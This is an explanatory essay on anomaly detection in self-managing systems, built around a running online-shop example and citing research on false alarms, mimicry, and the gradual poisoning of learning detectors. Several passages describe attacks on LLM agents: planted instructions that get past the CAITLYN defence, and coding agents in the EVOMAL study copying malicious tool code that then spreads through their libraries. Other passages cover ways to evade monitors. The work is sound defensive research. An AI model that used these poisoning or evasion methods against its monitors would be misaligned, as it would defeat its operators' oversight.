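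Sommer and Paxson argued that learning algorithms are best at finding more of what they have already seen. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal behaviour and must treat everything else as suspect. Real networks, however, constantly produce new behaviour that is harmless. Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap between the detector's report that something is unusual and the operator's need to know what it means.

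Both errors have occurred at the shop. When the manager added twenty servers on a Tuesday morning after a celebrity's recommendation, its behaviour was unusual but harmless. The dishonest engineer's backup was hostile but ran exactly on schedule. A more accurate baseline would not have prevented either error.

Sommer and Paxson advised engineers to aim anomaly detection at a narrow, well-understood target rather than abandon it. Forrest and colleagues had already done something similar by watching only privileged programs, which have wide access to a machine but a limited range of tasks. A departure from routine means more in a program that does few things. The drawback is that everything outside the chosen scope goes unwatched, including the use of stolen accounts.

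Xiao and colleagues likewise recommend finding out how attacks differ from ordinary activity before designing a detector. They examined one detector, Magic, on several datasets. It did better where hostile items differed more from harmless ones in the features it used, with a correlation of about 0.7 after they left out one outlier.

Context can also reduce false alarms. Yuan ran an earlier version of ARMOUR with and without information about which user action was in progress. With ten users, the version with this information raised 50 true alarms and 12 false ones. The version without it raised 52 true alarms and 1,894 false ones, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms were real. Many legitimate actions, such as routine maintenance, are rare overall and look suspicious unless the detector is told that somebody has just started one.

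Another answer is to act only when two detectors agree. If each had Axelsson's figures of a 99 per cent detection rate and a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate, the shop would get 19.6 true alarms a day and one false one. But this assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, and a new software release could easily trigger both at once for the same harmless reason.

Engineers can also combine detectors to miss fewer anomalies. *ClouDens* (2026) does this for a large cloud system, where different groups of measurements reveal different anomalies. Its best combination produced 153 false alarms over the test and about two alerts a day, few enough for a person to investigate. But wider coverage still came with more false alarms.

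### Imitating normal behaviour

An attacker who knows or can guess the baseline may be able to stay within it, which security researchers call a mimicry attack. The intruder in the experiment by Molina-Markham and colleagues did this by behaving like an ordinary user.

Efforts to reduce false alarms can make it easier for an attacker to imitate normal behaviour. Researchers who followed Forrest and colleagues often replaced the table of pairs with a list of complete sequences. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) found that the table of pairs produced significantly fewer false alarms than the list, but might be more vulnerable to mimicry. A table of pairs accepts any sequence whose pairs have all occurred before, even if the whole sequence is new. It therefore raises fewer false alarms over harmless variations, but gives an attacker more sequences to choose from.

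Axelsson warns that an attacker could gradually teach a learning detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal. This risk grows when a system retrains its detector often.

Having to imitate normal behaviour restricts an attacker, but a baseline protects least where normal access already reaches the valuable data. An intruder on one of the shop's web servers who wants to look normal cannot contact an unfamiliar address or copy the whole database in a minute. The server reads customers' orders all day, however, so the intruder could read them too, at an ordinary pace.

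### Detectors on real machines

Most research on provenance-based detectors uses data from exercises that DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran several years ago. Xiao and colleagues, from Tsinghua University, Tencent and Peking University, instead tested five such detectors on data from company computers and cloud servers. For one computer whose activity changed daily, they trained the detectors on one day's data and tested them on the following week's. Three of the five had false-alarm rates above 23 per cent, even without any attack.

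Another detector, Orthrus, kept false alarms below 1 per cent, but it flagged little overall. In a separate test with a staged attack, it flagged only one of 44 hostile items.

The false alarms had three main causes. Some activities had occurred in training but were rare, such as a Windows process that ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. Others were new, such as downloading many images during an online meeting. In other cases, file names, commands or internet addresses had changed. Xiao and colleagues then added a filter to Nodlink that groups similar processes and treats frequent ones as harmless. It cut the false-alarm rate from about 25 to about 10 per cent. An attack that repeats often might also pass through the filter. The researchers leave to later work the problem of removing false alarms without missing attacks.

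The DARPA data are much more predictable than logs from a real machine. In one of the main DARPA collections, more than 96 per cent of processes had less than 20 per cent unfamiliar log entries. On a real machine, only about 65 per cent of processes did, and for about a fifth every entry was unfamiliar.

Some detectors may also have learned less from these data than their scores suggest. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, compared several with a plain list of the program names and paths seen in training, raising an alarm for anything not on the list. On key measures, the list matched or beat the learned detectors they had selected on four DARPA datasets. On the dataset with fuller and more varied records, the researchers' own, more elaborate model ranked attacks better than the other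 learned detectors. But such a list would raise false alarms in a self-managing system, which installs unfamiliar software as part of its normal operation.

Scoring methods can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Moon and colleagues re-examined the output of ThreaTrace, which had a reported precision of 0.938, meaning that about 94 per cent of its detections seemed correct. Only 7 of its 994 alarms concerned items that its own labels marked as attacks. The scoring method gave credit for labelled items within two steps of an alarm in the graph, and did not count false alarms that were equally close. The audit also found that four of nine published implementations had used the test's attack labels to choose a model or threshold, which would be impossible in real use. In one set of experiments, removing this advantage lowered a detection score that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.16 to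 0.33.

*PIDSMaker* (2026) adds that most studies report a single training run, although results can vary considerably from one run to the next.

Language models may recognise more attacks in security logs, but the evidence is limited. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, found 45 of 51 anomalies and wrongly flagged 2 of 24 normal cases, a false-alarm rate of 8.3 per cent. OpenSearch, a conventional tool, found only 13 of the anomalies but raised no false alarms. With only 24 normal cases, a tool that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent, thousands of times the rate required for Axelsson's installation.

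*TraceAegis* (2025) learns the normal structure of a software agent's work and checks new activity against it. It outperformed several general-purpose language models on its own benchmark. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis has an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalies found, above 0.94 out of 1, but notes that it needs labelled templates for each kind of task. Another detector that the paper reviews, trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agents' activity, wrongly flagged 66.7 per cent of harmless records. Sendmail handles every message in much the same way, but a repair agent may assemble a new series of commands for each incident, which leaves little routine for a baseline to capture.

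## Detection when the system keeps changing itself

A repair agent that writes new commands for every incident is an extreme case, but even a simple autoscaler soon makes a fixed baseline out of date. Suppose each of the shop's web servers keeps 10 connections open to the database. The shop normally runs 20 servers, so the database has 200 connections, and the owner has set an alarm for anything above 250. On Friday evening the autoscaler adds 10 servers for the sale. The database now has 300 connections and the alarm goes off, although everything is working as it should.

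If the owner raised the limit to 350, an intruder on a quiet night with 20 servers could open 150 extra connections without setting off the alarm. A fixed limit has to allow for the largest configuration the manager may choose, so it is too loose for all the smaller ones.

### Subtracting the manager's own actions

A detector can use a self-aware manager's planning model, or self-model, to calculate what the system should look like now. It then judges only the residual, which is the observed behaviour minus the behaviour that the model predicts from the workload and the manager's own recent actions:

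$$r(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}\big(w(t),\, a(t)\big)$$

Here $y(t)$ is the measurement at time $t$, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $w(t)$ is the workload and $a(t)$ is the recent actions. The simplest self-model of the shop's database connections multiplies the number of servers by ten.

| Situation | Connections | Fixed alarm above 250 | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 servers, quiet night | 200 | Silent | 200 | 0 |
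| 30 servers, sale | 300 | Fires | 300 | 0 |
| 30 servers, 60 connections from elsewhere | 360 | Fires | 300 | 60 |
| 20 servers, 40 connections from elsewhere | 240 | Silent | 200 | 40 |
| 30 servers, five of which never connected | 250 | Silent | 300 | −50 |

The fixed alarm goes off during the harmless sale and misses the problems in the last two rows.

The prediction has to account for the timing of each action as well as its size. If a new server takes two minutes to start, a model that counts it as soon as it is ordered will predict 100 connections too many for two minutes. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, call the link such a model needs a "descriptive causal connection", meaning that the model changes whenever the running system does. They also recommend monitoring the adaptation process itself, including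 its settling time, which is the time from when the manager detects a need for change until the system reaches the desired state. A detector could ignore residuals during the usual settling time and raise an alarm only if they last longer. However, the detector would then be blind for a period after every action, and a Yo-Yo attacker could keep the shop in such periods for much of the day.

The alarm threshold for a residual depends on whether the servers vary independently or together. If each server's connections have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently, the total for 30 servers has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so 60 extra connections are 11 standard deviations above normal. If all the servers rise and fall together because they share the same customers, the total has a standard deviation of 30, and 60 extra connections are only 2 standard deviations above normal. Including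 the workload in the model removes much of this shared variation.

Yuan's experiment with ARMOUR gives some support to the general idea, since information about the users' current actions removed almost all of ARMOUR's false alarms. A self-model provides the same kind of information about the manager's actions.

### A perfect prediction of an unwarranted action

Suppose an attacker's fake requests cause the manager to add the ten servers. The self-model predicts 300 connections, the database has 300, and the residual is zero. The model predicts the action's effects but does not test whether the true state of the system warranted the action. If a planted log entry causes the repair agent to restore an old version of the database software, the model may likewise predict the old version's speed and memory use exactly. Improving the model would not help detect these attacks, because its predictions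 are already correct.

An intruder inside the manager can also falsify its records. If the intruder adds six nonexistent servers to them, the model predicts 360 connections, and the intruder's 60 no longer leave a residual. The detector therefore needs a record of actions that the manager cannot edit, such as the cloud provider's list of running machines.

### When the self-model goes out of date

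Suppose the residual of 60 appears just after a software release. The new version may keep 12 connections open per server, which makes 360 across 30 servers. That would be drift, and the self-model would need updating. Alternatively, an intruder may have opened the extra 60 connections that evening. Retraining the model would stop the alarm in either case, but in the second case it would also cause the model to classify the intruder's connections as normal.

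The simplest response to drift is to retrain on a schedule. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, argue that this works poorly for security because people have to keep labelling new data and cannot easily tell when an update is due. A late update can cause the detector to miss new threats or raise too many false alarms. Drift in normal behaviour is especially damaging to an anomaly detector because it has learned only normal behaviour.

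Their system, OWAD, retrains only when it finds evidence of drift.

1. It rescales the detector's scores so that they behave like probabilities. Raw scores may all crowd between 0.9 and 1, which hides changes.
2. It runs a statistical test of whether recent scores follow the same distribution as older ones.
3. If they do not, it looks for a small set of new items that, together with the old items that still apply, reproduces the new distribution. In the paper's example, with five old items and five new ones, an analyst has to check only two.
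4. It retrains the detector on the items that the analyst accepts as normal, and restricts changes to the parameters that matter most for its earlier knowledge.

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on network traffic, system logs and login records, and also tried it on logs from an electricity control system. It adapted better than earlier methods and needed fewer labels. An analyst must still judge whether a change is harmless drift or a real anomaly, because a detector trained only on normal data cannot distinguish them, and OWAD does not make each judgement easier.

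A more recent system also leaves this decision to people, but automates most of the work that follows. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, which updates a small language model that screens conversations with AI systems for the security company Sangfor. SESG measures how far each conversation is, in meaning, from the ten most similar training examples. A conversation counts as novel if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training data. When at least 30 novel conversations form a cluster, security staff decide whether it represents a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise. If they decide it is a new harm, other language models write about 4,000 training examples, and SESG retrains the screening model.

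Each SESG update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In the two months after SESG became Sangfor's main update method in April 2026, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. Staff can also report a threat themselves, which matters because if an attacker sends only 20 similar messages, they would never form a large enough cluster. SESG uses the current model's mistakes to decide which training examples to emphasise, so a flaw in one version can affect the training of the next.

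### Poisoning a little at a time

In warning about detectors that keep learning, Axelsson described what researchers now call poisoning. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* treats poisoning as drift that an attacker causes deliberately.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues showed this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. Their detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network. It subtracted these patterns and raised an alarm if too much traffic remained, so it too relied on a residual.

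The attacker controls one site and plans a flood attack for the following week. Until then, the site sends extra, highly variable traffic. When the detector retrains, PCA includes this variation among the network's main patterns. The detector then subtracts those patterns, which removes much of the flood too.

With clean training data, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. An attacker could double this rate by adding an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the affected links, with more added when the network was already busy. Adding 10 per cent raised the miss rate to 24 per cent. In a slower version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the traffic by 5 per cent each week for three weeks, after which the flood had a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection.

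Giving the detector more patterns to subtract did not help. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) then replaced ordinary PCA, which gives great weight to extreme values, with a more robust method. This makes the detector resistant to this kind of poisoning, with significantly fewer false alarms during an attack.

The shop's self-model is vulnerable to the same attack. Suppose it retrains every week and tolerates residuals of up to 5 per cent. An intruder who adds enough connections to increase the total by 5 per cent each week raises the model's estimate from 10 connections per server to 10.5, 11.0, 11.6 and then 12.2. After four weeks the model predicts about 365 connections for 30 servers, so the intruder's 65 connections cause no alarm.

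### How far an attacker can move the baseline

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, calculated the limits of such an attack on a simple detector. The detector represents each item as a point and accepts any point within a certain radius of a centre, which is the average of its training points. The attacker knows where the centre is and sends points just inside the edge, in the direction of the attack they want the detector to eventually accept. Each point moves the centre a little closer to that attack.

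Let $n$ be the number of original training points, $i$ the number of attack points and $D$ the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. If the attacker supplies all the new data, the result depends on whether the detector forgets:

- A detector that keeps all its data moves by at most $D = \ln(1 + i/n)$.
- A detector that keeps a fixed amount, discarding old data as new data arrives, can move by $D = i/n$.

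With 1,000 training points, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 attack points if the detector keeps its old data and about 3,000 if it discards old points as new ones arrive. Discarding old points lets a detector follow drift, but also makes it much easier to poison.

An attacker usually supplies only a share $\nu$ of the new data, and the rest comes from genuine users. An attack point moves the centre forward by $1/n$ radii, while a genuine point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so however long the attack lasts, the expected movement never exceeds

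$$E(D) \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

This is the ratio of attack data to genuine data. An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the data can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, and an attacker who supplies half can move it by a full radius.

Kloft and Laskov tested the calculation on real requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary, so an attacker would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic to hide one. In a simulation, the attack with the highest threshold failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16, close to the predicted 15.2.

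They think this requirement could be a major obstacle on busy sites. But for a shop with 200 genuine requests a second, it means only 12 to 36 extra requests a second. The Yo-Yo attack that Ben David and Bremler-Barr tested averaged 6.7 times normal traffic. If a detector accepted and learned from traffic on that scale, the bound would be 6.7 radii, which is no protection. If the shop keeps a separate baseline for each page, an attacker could also concentrate on a page that few people visit.

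The calculation assumes that the detector accepts all genuine data. As its centre moves away from normal behaviour, it may begin to reject some genuine requests, which then no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov suggest controlling the false-alarm rate as a defence, and *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, the longer version of their work, analyses this case. In a self-managing system, a rise in false alarms is a less clear sign of an attack, because a new software release can also cause one.

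### Poisoning that leaves the statistics unchanged

An attacker might be able to hide poisoning from an owner who monitors the detector's output, as OWAD does for drift. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) shows how this might work against image classifiers that adjust themselves to each batch of new images without the correct labels, a technique known as test-time adaptation.

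The attacker submits altered images to a shared classifier. These change how the classifier adjusts itself, so that it gives a label of the attacker's choice to any other image in the batch that carries a particular mark. Earlier attacks affected whole classes of images, and the sudden excess of one label could reveal them. The new attack succeeded on around 90 per cent of marked images, while the overall distribution of labels stayed close to normal. The owner cannot measure accuracy directly because there are no correct labels for new images.

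The attacker needs a copy of the original model, and the altered images must be in the same batch as the marked ones. The experiments used standard image collections, so the attack may not work on the shop's telemetry. Even so, the results show that normal-looking output statistics are weak evidence that a learning system is sound.

### A defence that writes its own rules

A defence can also learn by adding rules. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that protects language-model agents from planted instructions. It starts with 24 detection methods. When an attack gets through, a language model drafts a new rule, and a program tests the draft on known attacks and harmless text before using it.

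Liang and colleagues tried 200 new attacks on three agents. With CAITLYN's original methods, 77.0 to 79.5 per cent succeeded, about as many as with no defence. After CAITLYN had learned from its failures, 38.5 to 39.5 per cent succeeded. Three kinds of attack then almost never worked, but four others still succeeded 83 to 100 per cent of the time. In a separate test on attacks kept out of the learning process, the detection rate rose only from 16 to 30 per cent, with false alarms unchanged at 1.6 per cent.

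The researchers then gave an attacker the text of the new rules and five attempts to rewrite each blocked attack. Of 113 attacks, 38 got through. One further update caught all 38 but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.4 to 2.0 per cent. Liang and colleagues call this increase minimal, but it is fivefold, and most inputs are harmless. They also did not let the attacker try again after the update. Several such rounds of attack and update might make the defence too disruptive to keep.

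Owners of CAITLYN installations can also choose to share attack samples and rules through a central library. An attacker posing as an ordinary user could submit a false sample or a bad rule that makes every installation block harmless text or let a real attack through. Sharing is therefore off by default. No outside rule takes effect automatically, and each must pass automated checks and an audit by human experts.

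These precautions are sensible, but Liang and colleagues analysed library poisoning without testing it. They acknowledge that the risk then depends on how well the experts can recognise a plausible but poisoned contribution, and that anyone who takes over the operator's account can bypass the whole process.

### Agents that copy malicious code

The shop's repair agent might learn by saving the scripts it writes and consulting them later. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that agents of this kind can copy an attacker's code into their own tools. The researchers added eight malicious tools to a library of 232 harmless ones, and a coding agent took examples from that library. In each malicious tool, comments and other features made the harmful code look like a required part.

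The agents never ran the planted tools. But on 153 programming tasks, agents using six models wrote and saved new tools that reproduced the planted pattern 20.3 to 41.8 per cent of the time, and the harmful code in nearly all of these copies then ran. The researchers made copying more likely by asking for a reusable tool each time and choosing tasks that suited the library. On a broader set of 500 tasks, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which copied most often, fell from 41.8 to 25.8 per cent.

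Because the copies go into the library, the agent can find them and copy them again. Wu and colleagues removed the eight original tools after the first round. The infection died out or declined with three of the models but persisted with the other three. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, 68 per cent of tasks in the fifth round still produced a malicious tool.

They explain the difference with a formula like those that epidemiologists use for contagious diseases:

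$$\rho = c \times q \times \phi$$

Here $\rho$ is the average number of new malicious tools that each existing one produces in a round, $c$ the chance that the agent copies a tool it has looked up, $q$ how often it looks that tool up, and $\phi$ the share of new tools that stay in the library. The infection can sustain itself only if $\rho$ is above 1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro readily copied the tools it looked up, but its own tools were so specialised that later tasks rarely required them, and the infection collapsed. The formula wrongly predicted that the infection would spread, because it ignores competition between similar tools for a place in the search results.

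A baseline that treats the agent's own scripts as normal would miss these copies, and deleting the attacker's files would not remove them. A blocklist naming every planted tool matched none of 275 copies. Instructing the agent not to reproduce such supposedly required code was much more effective and cut the rate to at most 6.7 per cent.

Wu and colleagues also propose a quarantine in which the agent cannot look up a new tool until a curator has signed it. They prove that this stops the infection from spreading if nobody can forge the signature, although the original malicious tools can still cause harm. The quarantine also slows learning because every new tool has to wait for review.

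### Who monitors the self-model?

The quarantine works only if the agent cannot sign its own tools. A self-model needs a similar separation. If the manager can edit the model, the telemetry and the record of its own actions, an intruder who controls the manager can make all three agree. Comparing the manager's server count with the cloud provider's would expose the six servers that do not exist, as long as the manager cannot alter the provider's records.

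A second learning model could check the first, but an attacker might poison both with the same data, and the second would need monitoring too. A fixed check avoids this problem. For example, the owner could replay known attacks after each update to see whether the detector still catches them. This would reveal some kinds of poisoning, but not the attack by Nguyen and Nguyen, which affects only inputs with a mark the owner does not know about.

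Monitoring can also stop while the agent keeps running. CAITLYN lets text through when a check hits an error or takes too long, so that the agent stays responsive. An attacker who can overload the checks may therefore get malicious text through without disguising it. The owner needs a separate alarm for checks that did not finish.

To make slow poisoning easier to detect, the shop could keep a frozen copy of its self-model, one that does not learn, from a date when the owner had checked the system. After four weeks of poisoning, the current model predicts 365 connections for 30 servers, while the frozen copy still predicts 300. No weekly change exceeded 5 per cent, but the total is 22 per cent. The predictions would also differ after a legitimate release that uses 12 connections per server. Before allowing the self-model to retrain, the owner could run that release on an isolated test server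 and count its connections.

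## Telling an attack from a fault or a surge in demand

When the number of database connections differs from the self-model's prediction, the shop's owner knows that something has changed but not why. Finding the cause needs different techniques from finding the anomaly, as Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for power systems in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*. To find the cause, the owner has to compare explanations. Even a very unusual observation is evidence of an attack only if attacks produce it more often than faults or surges in demand do.

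### Crowds and attacks in web server logs

A flash crowd can overload a website just as a denial-of-service attack can. Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, looked for differences between the two in web server logs. Two logs recorded flash crowds. A site where viewers played along with a television show received 9.2 million requests in 100 minutes, and a site with the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election received 2.4 million in under five hours. The attack logs came from two sites where somebody tried to guess passwords and five that received requests from Code Red, a worm that spread between web servers.

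The researchers grouped visitors' addresses by network, so that customers of the same internet provider in the same area would usually fall into one group.

| Feature | Crowds | Attacks | Can an attacker copy the crowd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that had sent visitors before | 43% and 83% | 0 to 14% (Code Red) | Partly |
| Visitors per network | Many from a few large networks | Spread thinly over many networks (Code Red) | Partly |
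| Requests per visitor | Fell as the site slowed down | Steady, and sometimes very high | Yes |
| Files requested | Thousands, a few of them very popular | Usually one to three | Yes |

Familiar networks were among the best evidence that a surge was a crowd rather than an attack. Individual addresses were of little use, because most were new in both. Half of the shop's requests on Friday evening come from addresses it has never served, which is weak evidence of an attack. Requests from networks it had never served would be stronger evidence.

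These figures are based on few events. The broadcast and the election were both scheduled, and may have drawn people who already knew the site. The attack figures for familiar networks come from four sites that received between 28 and 192 Code Red requests each, far too few to slow a website. The largest Code Red log had more than 35,000 requests but no ordinary traffic, so Jung and colleagues could not tell which networks had visited before.

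Kandula, Katabi and colleagues (2005) reported in *Botz-4-Sale* that attackers were moving from plain floods to using tens of thousands of hijacked computers to imitate the browsing of many real visitors. Such computers can request popular pages and slow down when the site does. It is harder for an attacker to send requests from networks the shop has seen before, because the shop does not publish a list of them. Jung and colleagues expected that an attacker would need computers in a very large number of networks. But an attacker could instead hijack computers in the big networks that most customers use, or visit the shop quietly for a few weeks beforehand.

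Self-management weakens one of these clues even without an attacker. Visitors in the two crowds made fewer requests because busy servers answered them slowly. If the shop's manager adds servers in time, pages stay fast and real customers have no reason to make fewer requests.

Jung and colleagues recommend that an overloaded server choose which requests to discard based on request rates and whether it has had visitors from the same network before. They concede that this is unfair to customers in small networks, which are less likely to have sent a visitor before, but an overloaded server has to discard some requests. The argument is weaker for a shop that can add servers. If the shop had just started advertising in a new country, it would discard requests from the new customers its advertising had attracted.

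### Combining clues with Bayes' theorem

Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a surge. If the clues are independent once the cause is given, Bayes' theorem reduces to a multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times LR_3$$

Suppose the shop has traced 20 sudden rises in traffic to surges in demand for every one it has traced to an attack. The prior odds of an attack rather than a surge are then 1 to 20. Tonight's rise shows all the clues in this table, whose percentages are invented.

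| Clue | Share of attacks with it | Share of surges with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visitors come from unfamiliar networks | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Most requests are for one page | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Visitors slow down when the site does | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

The product of the ratios is 10, so the posterior odds of an attack are 10 to 20, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 1/3. A surge is still twice as likely as an attack, despite two clues that look alarming, because attacks were rare to begin with. Whether a probability of 1/3 is high enough to start blocking visitors depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

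Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong result when clues share a cause. If a foreign newspaper links to one of the shop's products, its readers arrive from unfamiliar networks and all open the same page. Suppose that 40 per cent of surges from unfamiliar networks concentrate on one page, the same share as among attacks. Once the unfamiliar networks have been counted, the concentration on one page is no further evidence of an attack, and its ratio should be 1 instead of 4. The odds of an attack become 2.5 to 20, a probability of 11 per cent. This is a third of the manager's earlier estimate, which counted the effect of the newspaper link twice.

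An attacker can distort the calculation more by controlling the clues. If the hijacked computers belong to familiar networks, browse many pages and slow down when the site does, the table gives ratios of 0.56 (50/90), 0.67 (60/90) and 0.5, and the probability of an attack falls from the manager's initial 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The ratios are based on earlier attackers, who did not know which clues the shop used. A competitor could also do the reverse by adding traffic from unfamiliar networks to a genuine surge so that the manager blocks customers.

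The comparison also leaves out any cause that nobody listed. If a bug makes the shop's mobile app repeat failed requests, traffic rises without an attack or a surge in demand, so comparing the odds of those two won't identify the cause. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by an engineer on Amazon's Kiro team, describes an agent that starts from a longer list. When fewer requests succeed, the possible causes include a shortage of capacity, fraud, a bad software release and a badly tuned alarm. The agent queries the logs to eliminate them one by one, and an engineer decides what to do. In one case, the agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after the alarm. The account is the company's own, and it gives no figure for how often the diagnoses are right.

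### Faulty sensors on a floodgate

Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to Dutch floodgates in *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*. An operator who sees a wrong water level might replace the sensor, but if an intruder is falsifying the readings, the new sensor's readings will be wrong too.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. In this one, the middle layer represents the cause of the wrong reading, either an attack or a technical failure. The layer above it contains conditions that make an attack more or less likely, and the layer below contains the results of tests the operator can run.

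With $n$ yes-or-no conditions, a full probability table for the cause has $2^{n+1}$ entries, or 2,048 for ten conditions. Nobody can estimate so many numbers sensibly. The researchers therefore assumed that each condition acts independently, which leaves one number per condition and one more for influences that nobody listed:

$$P(\text{attack}) = \Big[1-(1-v_L)\prod_i (1-v_i)\Big]\prod_j (1-d_j)$$

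Here $v_i$ is the strength of each condition present that makes an attack more likely, $d_j$ is the strength of each one that makes it less likely, and $v_L$ covers the unlisted influences. Suppose $v_L$ is 0.05, strangers can easily reach the sensor ($v$ = 0.3) and a guard patrols the site ($d$ = 0.5). The probability of an attack is then (1 − 0.95 × 0.7) × 0.5, or about 17 per cent, before the operator runs any test.

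Experts supplied the numbers, because the Dutch water sector had recorded few or no attacks and could not share the data it had. Technical failure is the default cause in the network for the same reason. Chockalingam and colleagues had no real floodgate or test installation to check the diagnoses on, so their work shows how to build such a network, but its accuracy is unknown. The shop's owner would have plenty of data about surges and faults, but might have as little about attacks.

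### Failures that happen together

Chess and colleagues contrast independent faults with an attacker's coordinated, hidden compromises. They add that some faults are easy to detect because they produce a recognisable pattern of failures. This suggests that failures that are both simultaneous and silent are another clue to an attack.

Comparing the odds of an attack and a fault is a poor test if independent faults are the only innocent explanation considered. By chance alone, five or more of the shop's nine storage servers would be down together about once in 80 million days. If the owner expects an attack on the servers once in 10,000 days, the odds favour an attack by 8,000 to 1. But if a bad software update also disables most of the servers once in 500 days, including it changes the odds to 20 to 1 against an attack.

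Cascading faults are common in self-managing systems because one manager changes many machines. Amazon's outage in October 2025 spread to other services through a single directory entry. An accident can also be both widespread and hidden. Chockalingam and colleagues cite the blackout in Ontario and the north-eastern United States, where a bug in the alarm system left operators unaware that they needed to redistribute power.

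How failures spread is better evidence than their number. In one incident Somarouthu describes, errors on a new AI model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the part of the system that had handled the request, and found that 96.5 per cent came from two isolated groups of servers. That finding led investigators to uneven quotas and a bug in another system the service relied on. An intruder who had taken over two groups of servers might have caused the same concentration of errors, so the concentration showed investigators where to look but not whether the cause was malicious.

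Ahsan and colleagues automate part of such a search. Their method is for software that manages small power sources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries, and it starts from the physical measurement mentioned in an incident report.

1. It finds the program variable that holds the measurement.
2. It traces the variable backwards through the code to the places where its value could have entered.
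3. It traces the variable forwards to the commands that it could have influenced.
4. It removes the less important steps and compares the remaining paths with the events in the logs, using patterns that experts have written for different causes.

A false reading that entered through a network message and one from a damaged panel may look identical on a graph, but the software and its logs can show that they arrived by different paths. The researchers tried the method on five case studies, which included false data, ordinary faults and attacks on the program's memory. In one scenario, they explored how the method can name the wrong cause. The five cases show that the method can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it does. The method also needs logs that the intruder has not altered.

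### Attacks that no reading can reveal

Sometimes the readings contain no trace of the attack at all. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out when this happens in systems such as power grids and water networks. Let $y(x,u,t)$ be the readings at time $t$ when the system starts in state $x$ and the attacker applies the input $u$. The attack is undetectable if and only if, for some pair of starting states,

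$$y(x_1,u,t) = y(x_2,0,t) \quad \text{at all times } t$$

The right-hand side does not include the attack, so the readings during the attack are identical to those from some normal operation. A monitor that receives the same readings in both cases must classify both the same way.

If two water tanks share one sensor that measures only the total amount of water, an attacker can empty one tank into the other without changing the reading. Better analysis of the total would not reveal the transfer, but a sensor on either tank would.

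An attacker has a harder task when the monitor models how the system behaves over time. Two metres and three metres may both be normal readings for the water level in a tank, but the level cannot rise by a metre in a second. A monitor that checks each moment separately would accept both readings, while one with a model of the flow would reject the jump. The attacker therefore has to keep the falsified readings consistent with the physics at every instant.

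The equations represent attacks and component failures in the same way, as unknown inputs. A thief and a leak that remove water from the same place at the same rate therefore produce the same readings. A monitor can detect the loss, but the readings cannot show whether it was deliberate. Locating the affected components can also be difficult. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that there is an attack on $k$ components that cannot be located if and only if there is an undetectable attack on at most $2k$ components.

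They assume a linear system and an attacker who knows its whole model and its state at all times, which few real attackers do. The basic argument holds without either assumption. If the dishonest engineer's backup produces the same telemetry as an honest one, the shop's manager cannot tell the two apart by any analysis of that telemetry.

### Random signals that expose a recording

An attacker who knows much less can record the sensor readings during normal operation and play them back while doing damage. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to burglars who loop a security video. The Stuxnet malware used a replay to help conceal its attack on Iranian uranium centrifuges.

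Replayed readings have the same statistics as real ones because they are recordings of earlier real readings. Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* that in some control systems the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate, so an alarm provides no information about whether an attack is under way. In others, the replayed readings drift away from the controller's predictions and the detector catches the attack.

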